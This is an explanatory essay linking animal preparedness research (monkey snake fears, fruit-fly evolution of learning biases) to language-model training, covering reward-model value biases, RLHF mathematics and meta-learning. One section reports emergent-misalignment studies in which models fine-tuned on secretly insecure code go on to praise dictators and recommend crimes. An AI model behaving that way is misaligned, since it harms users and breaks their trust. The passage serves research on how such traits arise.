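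Davey objected in 1995 that every frightened monkey in the films was really reacting to a snake. Some monkeys, such as wild vervets, react differently to different predators. If rhesus monkeys do the same, the observers may have recognised a snake alarm and ignored it when the screen showed flowers. Ohman and Mineka reply that there is no evidence that rhesus monkeys signal in this way. Even if Davey is right, the observers must have connected a snake-shaped object with a snake alarm without ever seeing a snake. That connection would itself be prepared, so the objection mainly changes the account of what the monkeys were ready to learn.

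Better reasons for caution are that the experiments compared only two reptiles with two harmless objects, and that some of the results in a second test apparatus fell just short of statistical significance. It is also unclear what makes a snake or crocodile special to a monkey that has never met one. Cook and Mineka's rubber toys had none of the qualities other researchers had suggested, such as sliminess, speed and sudden movement.

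### The fear module

In 2001 Ohman and Mineka proposed that mammals have a fear module, a fairly self-contained system that evolved to deal with life-threatening situations. It would be selective, so that threats from the evolutionary past, such as snakes or angry faces, activate it and become linked with harm more easily than other things do. People seldom develop phobias of cars or electrical sockets, though these kill many people today. The module would also be automatic, able to start before a person is aware of having seen anything.

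Another proposed feature is encapsulation, meaning that conscious thought can do little to stop the response once it has started. Someone with a phobia may know that a spider is harmless and still be terrified. Finally, the module would have its own neural circuit, centred on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that all mammals share. Ohman and Mineka think this circuit is much older than the brain areas that support language and deliberate thought, which would explain why reasoning has so little influence on it.

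Ohman and Mineka compare these features to the signs a doctor uses to diagnose an illness. No single feature proves that a system evolved for a purpose. Long practice, for example, can also make a response automatic. The monkey experiments support only the first feature, selectivity.

Some of the evidence from people is hard to interpret because the people were already afraid. In a 1989 experiment by Tomarken, Mineka and Cook, volunteers saw 72 pictures of snakes or spiders, flowers and mushrooms. A shock, a tone or nothing followed each picture in random order, with a shock after a third of the pictures of each kind. Volunteers who feared the animals greatly overestimated how often shocks had followed them, but judged the other combinations fairly accurately. Those with little fear showed only a slight, statistically insignificant tendency in the same direction. The overestimate could therefore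 be a result of a phobia rather than a cause of it.

### Do these fears resist extinction in people?

In the standard human experiment, volunteers see two kinds of picture, and a mild shock follows only one kind. Some volunteers see snakes and spiders, and others see flowers and mushrooms. The experimenters detect tiny changes in sweating by measuring how well the skin conducts electricity. When the shocks stop, they check whether volunteers keep responding differently to the two kinds of picture for longer if the pictures show animals rather than plants.

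Both groups usually learn within a few trials, which leaves little room for one to learn faster. So the human evidence for preparedness depends heavily on extinction. It also can't separate the effects of evolution from those of culture, since nearly everyone has heard frightening things about snakes.

Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 such studies in 2018. Extinction was significantly slower for snakes and spiders in only 10 of the studies' 27 tests. They concluded that the effect replicates poorly, and suggested that journals' preference for positive results might explain the early successes of Öhman's group.

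Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objected to counting successes and failures. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. If the average power is 40%, about 60% of studies will miss a real effect, so a majority of failures is weak evidence against the effect. Del Giudice also corrected some entries. One study had never run the relevant test, and another belonged among the successes. The corrected count was 11 successes in 26 tests.

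He then examined the 11 successes using p-curve analysis. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. If there were no effect and researchers had published only their lucky results, the significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If researchers had kept adjusting their analyses until they got a value under 0.05, the p-values should bunch just below that threshold. Nine of the 11 were below 0.025, which suggests that selective reporting can't explain all the successes and that there is probably a real effect.

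But the effect seems to be small. After leaving out the studies by Ohman's group, Del Giudice estimated that it accounts for about 1% of the variation in responses that other factors in the experiments don't explain. A study would need roughly 100 to 230 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but the typical study had 54. Del Giudice accepts that preparedness may be too weak to explain phobias.

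His table gives more reason for doubt than his conclusion implies. All eight usable tests from 1975 to 1981 succeeded, but only three of the 18 later ones did. That is 17%, while he calculates that a typical study should have had at least a 27% chance of detecting even the smaller effect. The difference could be luck, but the largest entry, a 1986 series by E. W. Cook, Hodes and Lang with 292 people in total, also found no significant effect, though it should have been big enough to detect one.

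Ohman and Mineka's account of that series offers a possible explanation. Some volunteers heard a loud noise instead of receiving a shock, and snakes and spiders had no advantage with noise alone. The advantage appeared when the experimenters added a vibration to the noise, and more clearly when they used shocks. Perhaps people link small animals specifically with injuries to the skin, in which case pooling all the volunteers would hide the effect. This would fit selective association, but researchers would need to test it in a large study planned in advance.

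Angry faces are another supposedly prepared cue. In *Angry and fearful compared to happy or neutral faces as conditional stimuli*, Ney, O'Donohue and colleagues (2022) found 30 relevant studies and combined the results of 18. People's skin responses were larger to angry or fearful faces than to happy or neutral ones, even before any conditioning. How strongly people linked the faces with the unpleasant outcome also showed small to moderate differences, which were clearer in comparisons with neutral faces than with happy ones. Ney and colleagues think this is probably because neutral faces are less arousing. If so, part of the apparent preparedness comes from how arousing a face is, regardless of what follows it.

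The evidence supports preparedness theory reasonably well as an account of what monkeys easily learn to fear. In people, the evidence suggests that such fears are at most modestly resistant to extinction, much less than Seligman's theory of phobias requires. The predispositions to acquire a fear easily and to keep it seemed to go together, but they may therefore need separate explanations.

### Inherited biases in reward models

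Developers make a reward model by training an existing language model on people's preferences. They might hope that its scores then depend only on those preferences.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by having reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom". The same developer trained both on the same preference data.

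To see whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues tested 10 leading reward models on 54 versions of such questions. They sorted the answers using a psychologists' list of words about agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" or "skills") and communion (relationships with others, as in "love" or "friends"). Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, which makes it unlikely that Llama models give agency words high scores in any context.

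The difference was of medium size. Among the 10 highest-scoring words, reward models built on Gemma averaged five communion words and no agency words, while those built on Llama averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Communion words therefore outnumbered agency words in both groups, but by a smaller margin for Llama.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same bias in the underlying language models by measuring the probability each model assigned to the words as answers. The same split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, so the bias was there before any post-training. But comparing Llama with Gemma doesn't identify the cause, because they differ in many ways besides their pretraining text. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to change only the pretraining text.

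A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is also hard to call a value if a value has to affect choices in unfamiliar situations. Most of the evidence concerns one-word answers, though earlier experiments with longer answers gave similar results. The evidence shows more directly that a reward model can pass on preferences that weren't in the data its developer chose.

### How much reward it takes to change an answer

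When developers train a language model with a reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which prevents it from chasing high scores with strange text. The training then aims for the highest average reward minus 1/β times the distance between the new model's probabilities and the old ones. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the new model finds its own answers than the old one did.) The ideal result has an exact form:

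π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(β r(x,y)) / Z

Here π_base(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to request x, and π_r(y|x) is the probability after training. The reward for the answer is r(x,y), and a larger β gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty. Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

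For two answers to the same request, Z cancels out:

π_r(a) / π_r(b) = [π_base(a) / π_base(b)] × exp(β [r(a) − r(b)])

Suppose the starting model assigns probability 0.2 to answer a and 0.002 to answer b. If both earn the same reward, a remains 100 times as probable as b, however long training lasts. For b to become as probable as a, its reward must exceed a's by ln(100)/β, or about 4.6/β. With β = 1, an advantage of one point would still leave a about 37 times as probable as b.

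This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model's probabilities in place of the prior and the exponential of the reward in place of the evidence. The required advantage grows slowly, since an answer 10 times rarer needs only 2.3/β more reward. So in principle, a clear and consistent reward can overcome even a large initial bias, as long as the starting model gives the desired answer some probability above zero.

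In practice, rarity matters more than the formula implies, because the model receives rewards only for answers it writes. In groups of eight answers, as in the reinforcement learning method described earlier, an answer with a probability of 0.2 appears at least once in about 83% of groups, compared with about 1.6% for an answer with a probability of 0.002. Training may end before the model has written the rarer answer often enough to learn from its reward.

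The formula also shows how pretraining can bias the result in two ways. The starting model's probabilities affect those of the trained model, and if the reward model was built on a pretrained model, that model's bias also affects the rewards. Weakening the penalty reduces only the first effect.

Christian and colleagues also ran the formula in reverse. If Llama were the result of training Gemma with some reward, that reward would be, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, the logarithm of the ratio of Llama's probability for each answer to Gemma's. This log ratio exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever use, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored highest, and only a formatting symbol scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of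 different sizes, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

### How far preference data reduced the gap

The experiments with monkeys gave similar learners the same frightening lesson about different objects. Christian and colleagues instead varied the learner, training their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings.

In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first third of training, as the Llama model's scores rose for some communion words and the Gemma model's scores rose for some agency words, and then stayed about the same. Other runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs. The amount of data affected the gap, but its source made little difference. It took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap.

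This figure is only a rough guide. Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more towards communion than Gemma, and when an exploratory test used it as the starting model, 100,000 pairs were not enough to close the gap with either of the other models. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved the model's biases.

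General preference data also isn't designed to change how a model ranks love and freedom. Most pairs probably have little to do with either, so the bias may have lasted partly because later training hardly addressed it. Removing the bias might take far fewer examples if they targeted it directly, but Christian and colleagues didn't test that.

### Emergent misalignment

A model can acquire a broad unwanted trait from narrow data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48 they had fixed in advance. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026)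 describes such models praising dictators and recommending crimes after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples.

Training on almost identical code had much less effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security course, so insecure code alone doesn't explain the result. As with the cheese preferences, the original data fit both a narrow conclusion (this assistant writes unsafe code) and a broad one (this assistant is malicious). That request gives an honest assistant a good reason to write the same code, so the examples no longer favour the broad conclusion.

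Betley and colleagues later found the effect in base models, which have not been trained as assistants. They varied the labels on the two speakers in the fine-tuning conversations and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Labels: "User" and "Assistant" | Labels: "User_1" and "User_2" |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Insecure code | 58.2% | 5.6% |

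Post-training therefore isn't necessary for emergent misalignment. The labels mattered a great deal, perhaps because a base model was trained on a lot of text about AI assistants and so infers more about character from an assistant's bad code than from an anonymous second user's. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but the labels probably wouldn't matter so much if the model were only learning to write flawed code.

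The effect can arise from reinforcement learning as well as from written examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) showed this in models trained to reason.

### What makes a narrow lesson spread

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations. In one, the model infers from the examples what kind of author would write them and applies that inference everywhere. In the other, the adjustments that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. The first implies that the connection between bad advice on one topic and bad behaviour in general exists before fine-tuning.

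To look for it, Nadaf took Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with no harmful fine-tuning, and ran the same answers through it twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from how it represented the speaker. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport.

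Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while blocking this pattern of activity, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses something the model already has. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could teach the task and prevent it from affecting other behavior. The model had also already been through post-training, so the pattern may not come from pretraining. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, while the version for a security course led to them 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. The contrast that made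 the original finding interesting therefore didn't appear in this model's answers, although Nadaf did detect a small difference of the expected kind in the first step of training.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, checked whether the questions that drew harmful answers from a pretrained model also drew them from the model after post-training and narrow fine-tuning. On the two larger sets of questions, the correlation was modest, averaging about 0.3. The model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of the later variation in scores. The fine-tuning data also mattered, since different narrow datasets led to bad answers on different questions.

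Usually, the better a model learned the narrow data, the more broadly misaligned it became. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules, but none taught the task equally well without also causing broad misalignment. They cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. In Seligman's terms, the broad lesson would be more prepared than the narrow one, even though the narrow one is enough to fit the data.

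A small artificial experiment gives more direct evidence about pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of the misaligned behaviour a model saw in pretraining, then fine-tuned it on one narrow misaligned task. The paper suggests that when a task is hard, misalignment spreads to other areas only if the model saw enough of it in pretraining. The tasks were simple symbolic exercises, so this may not hold for a model trained on much of the web.

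### How robust the effect is

Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in many kinds of models, sometimes by adjusting very few weights. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the measured rate can differ substantially when a different judge scores the same answers or when the threshold for a bad answer changes. Some of the apparent misalignment may also be a general loss of ability. A model that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine could be malicious or just less capable, and a single score can't distinguish the two.

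*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tested whether the misalignment could be reversed. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, but this was largely a side effect of differences in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could make models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. The misalignment was evidently not permanent, and conclusions about how easily it fades can depend on a detail as minor as answer length.

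These cycles also bear on whether models learn bad behaviour especially readily. Cook and Mineka showed two groups of monkeys the same terror for the same length of time, paired with snakes for one group and flowers for the other, so they could conclude that monkeys learn to fear snakes more readily. A comparable test for models would match narrow examples of good and bad conduct for length, difficulty and number, then measure how broadly models generalised from each set. Until someone runs that test, emergent misalignment is better evidence that models readily turn narrow lessons into broad traits than that they learn bad traits especially readily.

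## How evolution sets a learning bias

Laboratory monkeys that had never encountered snakes learned to fear them from a film, so their readiness to learn this probably didn't come from experience. Natural selection is the usual explanation, but nobody can observe how it acted on the monkeys' ancestors. Fruit flies, however, can produce a new generation every two weeks, so biologists can choose the conditions themselves and see which learning biases evolve. Computer scientists have run similar experiments with neural networks.

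### What a bias saves

Learning from experience can be slow and dangerous. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, gives the examples of young birds that die because they are still bad at finding food, and bumblebees that need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently. A rat that had to be ill five times to identify a bad food might die before it could use what it had learned. If tastes predicted illness for the rat's ancestors and still do, a rat that learns to avoid a food after one bad meal has a clear advantage.

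An animal also senses far more than it could test. In *"Prepared learning" in bats*, Carter (2016) argues that all learning is therefore prepared to some degree, since an animal needs rules about what to connect with what before it can learn anything.

Two bat species differ in how readily they learn to find food by shape. *Glossophaga soricina* drinks nectar and may return to the same flower 30 times in a night. It learns the location of food at once. But when experimenters put food behind one of two very different shapes and kept swapping their positions, the bats needed more than 5,000 trials to choose correctly 85% of the time. A bat of the insect-eating species *Myotis nattereri* once accidentally slid into a round white bowl of mealworms. In a later test, it attacked an empty round bowl 20 times and a square bowl full of audibly rustling mealworms only twice. Other researchers then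 trained four more bats of this species, and all four learned to associate a shape with food.

These differences make sense, because flowers stay in place while insects move. But different laboratories tested the two species using different tests, and Carter wants one study to test many species with the same design. Mery cautions more generally that comparing species shows the pattern evolution has left but not the process that produced it.

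### A model based on reliability

*Experimental Evolution of Prepared Learning* (2014), by the biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens, turns the usual explanation into a simple mathematical model. Its key variable is the "statistical reliability of the association between stimulus, action and consequence", according to the University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL, 2014), where Dunlap works. For example, a fly might see the colour of a dish of food (the stimulus), lay eggs there (the action), and lose the eggs (the consequence). The association is reliable if a colour that once went with a bad outcome will go with it again.

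Suppose a fly tastes something bitter in a blue dish that smells of orange. Later it must choose between a blue dish and a yellow dish. One smells of orange and the other of pineapple. If colour is 100% reliable and smell is 50% reliable, a fly that avoids blue is always right. A fly that avoids the smell of orange is right only when the blue dish smells of orange, which is half the time and no better than chance. Over many generations, flies that readily learn about colour should leave more offspring. If smell is the reliable cue, flies that readily learn about smell should have the advantage.

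Sometimes an animal does better not to learn at all. McLinn and Stephens, in *What makes information valuable*, developed a related model, which predicts that animals will follow a signal if its reliability exceeds the certainty of the environment, and will otherwise choose whatever is usually best. For example, if orange dishes are the better choice in 80% of generations, a fly that always chooses orange is right 80% of the time. It would do worse by learning from a signal that is right 70% of the time, and better by learning from one that is right 90% of the time.

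Dunlap also tested this idea by evolving flies for 30 generations in environments that differed in how reliable experience was and how fixed the best action was (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*). The combination determined whether learning evolved. *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2016) adds that a prepared association depends on how often the relevant events occur. If an animal rarely encounters them, selection for learning even a perfectly reliable link between them is weak.

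### Flies in four artificial worlds

To test the model, Dunlap and Stephens let flies choose between two egg-laying sites that differed in colour and smell. One site had previously contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid, and eggs laid at the wrong site would not survive. The experimenters controlled how reliably colour and smell each predicted the wrong site. Carter describes four such environments, with 10 populations of flies in each.

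| World | Colour as a guide to quinine | Smell as a guide to quinine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always reliable | Half as reliable |
| 2 | Half as reliable | Always reliable |
| 3 | Reliable | Reliable |
| 4 | Unreliable | Unreliable |

After 40 generations, the experimenters tested what the flies learned from encountering quinine. Flies from the world where only smell was reliable had become better at linking quinine with smells and worse at linking it with colours. Flies from the world where only colour was reliable had changed in the opposite way. Both results matched the model's predictions.

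Dunlap called earlier explanations of prepared learning "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", meaning judgement with hindsight. Researchers could always observe that rats learn about tastes and then imagine a past in which tastes had mattered. The fly experiment avoids this circularity, which was present in Seligman's original idea, because the history came first and the prediction followed from it. The design also rules out the possibility that laboratory life simply improves one kind of learning, since all the populations lived in the laboratory but their biases went in different directions.

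The experiment reproduces only part of what Garcia found. His rats linked tastes with illness and lights with shock, but the flies had only one bad outcome to learn about. Flies from the colour world might link colours with quinine in particular, or they might pay more attention to colours whatever the outcome. Adding a second outcome, such as a shock, would help to separate these explanations. Nobody can now test the same evolved populations, because Dunlap's laboratory lost them in the pandemic shutdown, according to its page *experimental evolution of cognition*.

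### Selection for learning ability

Before Dunlap and Stephens, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki asked whether flies could evolve to learn better in general. Breeders can produce better learners by choosing the parents. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports that learning in parasitic wasps improved within 10 generations when experimenters bred only from females that returned to a colour they had been trained on. But that method selects for better learning regardless of any harm to the animal.

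Mery and Kawecki used experimental evolution, in which the experimenter designs an environment but doesn't choose which animals breed. *Experimental Evolution and Economics* (Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens, 2015) uses birds' beaks to explain how this differs from selective breeding. A breeder who wants larger beaks lets the birds with the largest beaks mate. Someone using experimental evolution would give the birds large seeds for many generations and see whether larger beaks evolve.

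In each generation, 150 flies from each of eight populations had three hours to lay eggs on two foods, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. One of the foods also contained quinine, which is bitter. The flies then got fresh dishes of both foods without quinine for two more three-hour periods. The next generation came from 250 eggs laid in the last period on the food that had not been bitter. A fly that remembered which food to avoid would tend to leave more descendants, but so would a fly that laid more eggs. Eight control populations went through the same routine without quinine.

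The bitter food alternated between pineapple and orange each generation. An inborn liking for orange would have helped a fly's offspring in one generation and hurt them in the next, so the reliable way to succeed was to learn which food was bitter. From about the 15th generation, the selected flies clearly avoided the food that had been bitter several hours earlier. The published account covers 51 generations, although the selected flies improved little after the first 20.

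Mery and Kawecki then measured how much training the flies needed. They shut flies in a tube with bitter food for 45 minutes at a time and then offered them both foods without quinine. Selected flies changed their preference after one session. Control flies needed three sessions to learn to avoid pineapple and five to learn to avoid orange. After seven sessions the two groups performed almost identically, so the selected flies had evolved to learn faster but not to reach a higher level. The selected flies also remembered longer. Three hours after training, they still avoided the food that had been bitter, while the controls showed no detectable effect after two hours.

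Without training, the selected flies had the same preferences as the controls, which rules out a change in inborn taste. The selected flies also learned better about apple and tomato, which their ancestors had never encountered in the experiment. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, reports that they were also better at avoiding a smell paired with violent shaking, a task that involved neither food nor egg-laying. Selection on one narrow task had improved a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant events.

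Mery and Kawecki never made one type of cue less reliable than another, so selection did not favor weaker learning about either type. Their result is therefore consistent with the four-worlds experiment, in which flies got better at one kind of learning and worse at another. Evolution seems able to change both the general speed of learning and the balance between cues, depending on which changes are useful in the environment.

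Wild species also show some specialization in what they learn, though it isn't always easy to explain. Burns and Saltz (2024), in *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli*, compared two closely related fruit flies. *Drosophila sechellia*, which lives almost entirely on one toxic fruit, learned to avoid a flavour paired with quinine but, unexpectedly, learned to approach a visual pattern paired with quinine. *D. simulans*, which eats many fruits, showed no learning in either test, although another team has found that it can learn to avoid smells paired with an electric shock.

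### The price of learning well

Flies can evolve to learn faster in a few dozen generations. Kawecki argues that wild flies haven't already done so because better learning has drawbacks. In one test, larvae from either the selected or the control populations competed for scarce food with larvae of a white-eyed strain. Control flies made up about 80% of the survivors when they competed against this strain, while selected flies made up only about 55%. Crosses between populations ruled out inbreeding as the explanation, so the genes that improved learning probably made the larvae weaker competitors, whether or not they ever had anything to learn.

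Selected females' lives were also 15% shorter than those of controls, and selected males' lives were 10% shorter. Conversely, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies from long-lived populations learned almost 40% less well when young. Flies that evolved to survive on very poor food also became worse learners. Using the ability has a further drawback. When Mery gave flies something to learn every day, they laid fewer eggs than similar flies with nothing to learn.

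These experiments show why an animal can't simply evolve to learn everything quickly. A bias is one way to use a limited learning ability where it is most likely to help. None of the experiments measured the disadvantages of a bias on their own.

### When the answer becomes innate

When the right answer never changes, evolution can build in the answer itself. Mery and Kawecki tested this in flies by making the same food the right choice in every generation. Some populations could rely only on inborn preference, while others could also learn from quinine in the wrong food. Learning might either speed up the evolution of an inborn preference or slow it by letting flies correct a wrong preference.

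When orange was the right food, flies that could learn evolved a weaker inborn preference for it than flies that couldn't. When pineapple was the right food, they evolved a stronger one. Kawecki hypothesizes that the starting preferences explain this, though other explanations remain possible. The original flies laid about 57% of their eggs on orange and about 40% on pineapple. Experience should change behaviour most in flies with no strong preference. If most flies already prefer the right food, learning helps the others catch up, which leaves less difference in behaviour for selection to act on. If most prefer the wrong one, learning most helps those with the weakest preference for it, which widens the difference.

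### How many pairings a prior saves

Bayes' rule, which earlier described how a rat might choose between taste and light, can also show how much experience a bias saves. Suppose a rat is weighing whether a certain taste causes illness or whether the two came together by chance. Each time illness follows the taste, the event is 10 times as probable if the taste is the cause as it is otherwise. Each pairing then multiplies the odds of a causal link by 10:

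odds after n pairings = [p / (1 − p)] × 10ⁿ

Here p is the prior probability of a causal link. To be more than 95% confident in the link, the learner needs odds above 0.95/0.05 = 19. The table shows its confidence for three values of p.

| Pairings | Prior of 0.3 | Prior of 0.001 | Prior of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 81% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 98% | 9% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 50% | 0% |
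| 4 | 99.98% | 91% | 0% |
| 5 | 99.998% | 99% | 0% |

The learner with a prior of 0.3 passes 95% after two pairings, and the one with a prior of 0.001 needs five. The learner with a prior of zero never learns, because zero multiplied by 10 is still zero. In Seligman's terms, the link is prepared for the first learner and contraprepared for the last.

Three extra pairings can substantially lower a rat's chance of survival. If each poisonous meal kills one rat in 10, about 81% of rats survive two such meals and only 59% survive five. On average, the best prior matches how often such links are real. If 30% of new tastes followed by illness in the ancestors' environment had caused that illness, the best prior for a rat would be 0.3.

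A low prior can't easily explain why the nectar-drinking bats needed more than 5,000 trials to learn about shapes. Under the formula, making the prior 10 times smaller adds only one pairing, so even a prior of one in a billion would require just 11. A better explanation is that the bats learned very little from each trial, perhaps because they kept attending to location. A learning bias can therefore affect how much a learner takes from each experience as well as what it expects at the start.

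### Learning a good starting point

Meta-learning is probably the closest computational counterpart to the evolution of a learning bias. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights for one task, whereas meta-learning looks for starting weights from which the network can learn any task in a family with little data.

A well-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. It has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the network starts from weights θ and learns task i from a few training examples:

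θᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Lᵢ is the network's error on the task, and ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest. The network takes a step in the opposite direction, and α sets the size of the step. In the outer loop, the method tests each trained network on new examples of its task and adjusts the starting weights:

θ ← θ − η ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ)

The outer loop measures errors on the new examples after the inner loop has finished, but it takes the gradient with respect to the original starting weights. It therefore changes the starting point in the direction that would have made learning from it go better. The number η sets the size of this change.

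A network with a single weight illustrates this. Each task has a target number, the error is the squared distance from that target, and one inner step moves the weight halfway there. The targets in this family are 8 and 12. From a starting weight of 0, one step reaches 4 or 6, with errors of 16 and 36. The outer loop moves the starting weight towards 10, from which one step reaches 9 or 11, each with an error of 1. A weight of 10 is a good starting point for learning either task, though it solves neither. It is a worse starting point than 0 for a task whose target is −50.

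After each outer step, MAML discards the trained networks and keeps only the adjusted starting weights. Similarly, the offspring in Mery and Kawecki's experiment inherited only the genes of flies that had learned pineapple was bitter, not the knowledge itself. But MAML calculates which change to the starting weights would have helped, while natural selection can only act on existing variation.

### Language biases from a chosen set of languages

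*Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning* (McCoy, Grant and colleagues, 2020) showed early on that this method can install biases a researcher has chosen. It used a theory of how languages form syllables, which holds that all languages share four preferences: syllables should begin with a consonant, they should not end with one, speakers should not add sounds, and speakers should not drop them. These preferences often conflict, and languages differ in which ones take priority. One language might leave the word "kep" unchanged, another might add a vowel to make "ke-pa", and a third might drop the last consonant to make "ke".

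McCoy and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial languages that followed this theory. For each language, they trained a small network on 100 examples, tested it on 100 others, and used MAML to adjust its starting weights. They then tested the network on 1,000 new languages of the same kind. After training on 100 examples of a language, it answered 98.8% of the test items exactly right, compared with 6.5% for a network with the same design but random starting weights.

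These scores show that the network learned fast, but not that it learned one kind of language more easily than another. To test for a bias, the researchers counted how many examples the network needed to reach 95% accuracy on languages that followed the theory and on languages that broke it, for instance by preferring syllables that end in a consonant. This count is almost the same measure as N, the number of examples used earlier for values.

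| Languages compared | Ratio of examples needed, after meta-learning | Ratio of examples needed, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Different preferences vs. the theory's preferences | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| No consistent priorities vs. consistent priorities | 97.1 | 3.6 |
| No consistent set of preferences vs. a consistent set | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The random network also learned some of the favoured languages slightly more easily, presumably because they are simpler, so the effect of meta-learning is the difference between the two columns. Meta-learning greatly strengthened the first two biases and barely strengthened the third. It also reduced the number of examples needed to learn the languages that violated the theory. Meta-learning therefore made the network better at learning in general and also more biased, much as the two fly experiments did separately.

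The network also applied rules well to kinds of syllable missing from its training examples. For instance, if a language adds a consonant to the front of a syllable such as "ap", it should do the same to a syllable consisting only of "a", and the network could apply this rule after seeing examples of only the first kind. But it did much worse outside the range of its meta-training. Its accuracy fell to 59% on words of six sounds, one more than the longest in its meta-training.

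McCoy and colleagues stress that these are soft biases. The network still learned the unusual languages, but more slowly. They consider this realistic because almost every supposed universal of human language has exceptions. Arrernte, an Australian language, may be an exception to the theory of syllables they used. In the Bayesian example, a soft bias corresponds to a prior of 0.001 and a hard rule to a prior of zero.

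Later work showed that a network can acquire a structural bias without an outer loop. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) pretrained GPT-2-sized language models on a billion tokens of meaningless artificial text. In one artificial language, the tokens formed matching pairs that always nested, like brackets. In a second, the pairs could cross. A third repeated every block of 10 random tokens, and a fourth was completely random. They then trained each model on Wikipedia articles in English, Japanese or Basque and measured how well it predicted new text.

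For all three human languages, models that began with crossing pairs did best, followed by those that began with nested pairs, then repetition, then random tokens. Mixing just 1% of the crossing language into the nested one also significantly improved performance. The artificial and human languages had no vocabulary in common, so the models must have carried over something about structure.

This is closer to how developers train large language models, since pretraining keeps the weights it produces and doesn't explicitly search for weights that will make later learning easy. It also suggests that a developer could choose a model's biases by choosing its early training text. The cheese experiments were an attempt to do this with documents about values. But a preference for certain patterns of brackets or syllables is very different from honesty, and neither of these studies tested values.

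### Which lessons are worth building in

Under the reliability model, a bias is worth installing to the degree that its lesson will stay true when people use the AI. Suppose a bias saves three training examples whenever its lesson holds but adds 12 whenever it doesn't. The two balance when the lesson holds 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 3 = 0.2 × 12. Below 80%, the developer would do better with no bias. If the bias favors a value, a wrong lesson may also cause harm before anyone corrects it, which would raise the threshold.

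A disposition not to deceive users would be right in nearly every setting. It would also be needed constantly, which also counts in its favour on Dunlap and Stephens's account. A disposition to treat questions about lethal drug doses as suspicious is less reliable. It might be sensible in an app for teenagers but would hinder hospital nurses, who need to know such doses. A developer could leave that lesson to later training or to instructions for each product, where it is easier to change.

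Dunlap and Stephens kept each world's reliabilities fixed for 40 generations, so a bias that helped a fly's ancestors would help the fly too. An AI developer has to estimate in advance how reliable a lesson will be, often for uses that don't exist yet. When that estimate is uncertain, a soft bias is safer than a hard one because later training with enough examples can still overturn it.

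## Setting a model's biases through its pretraining text

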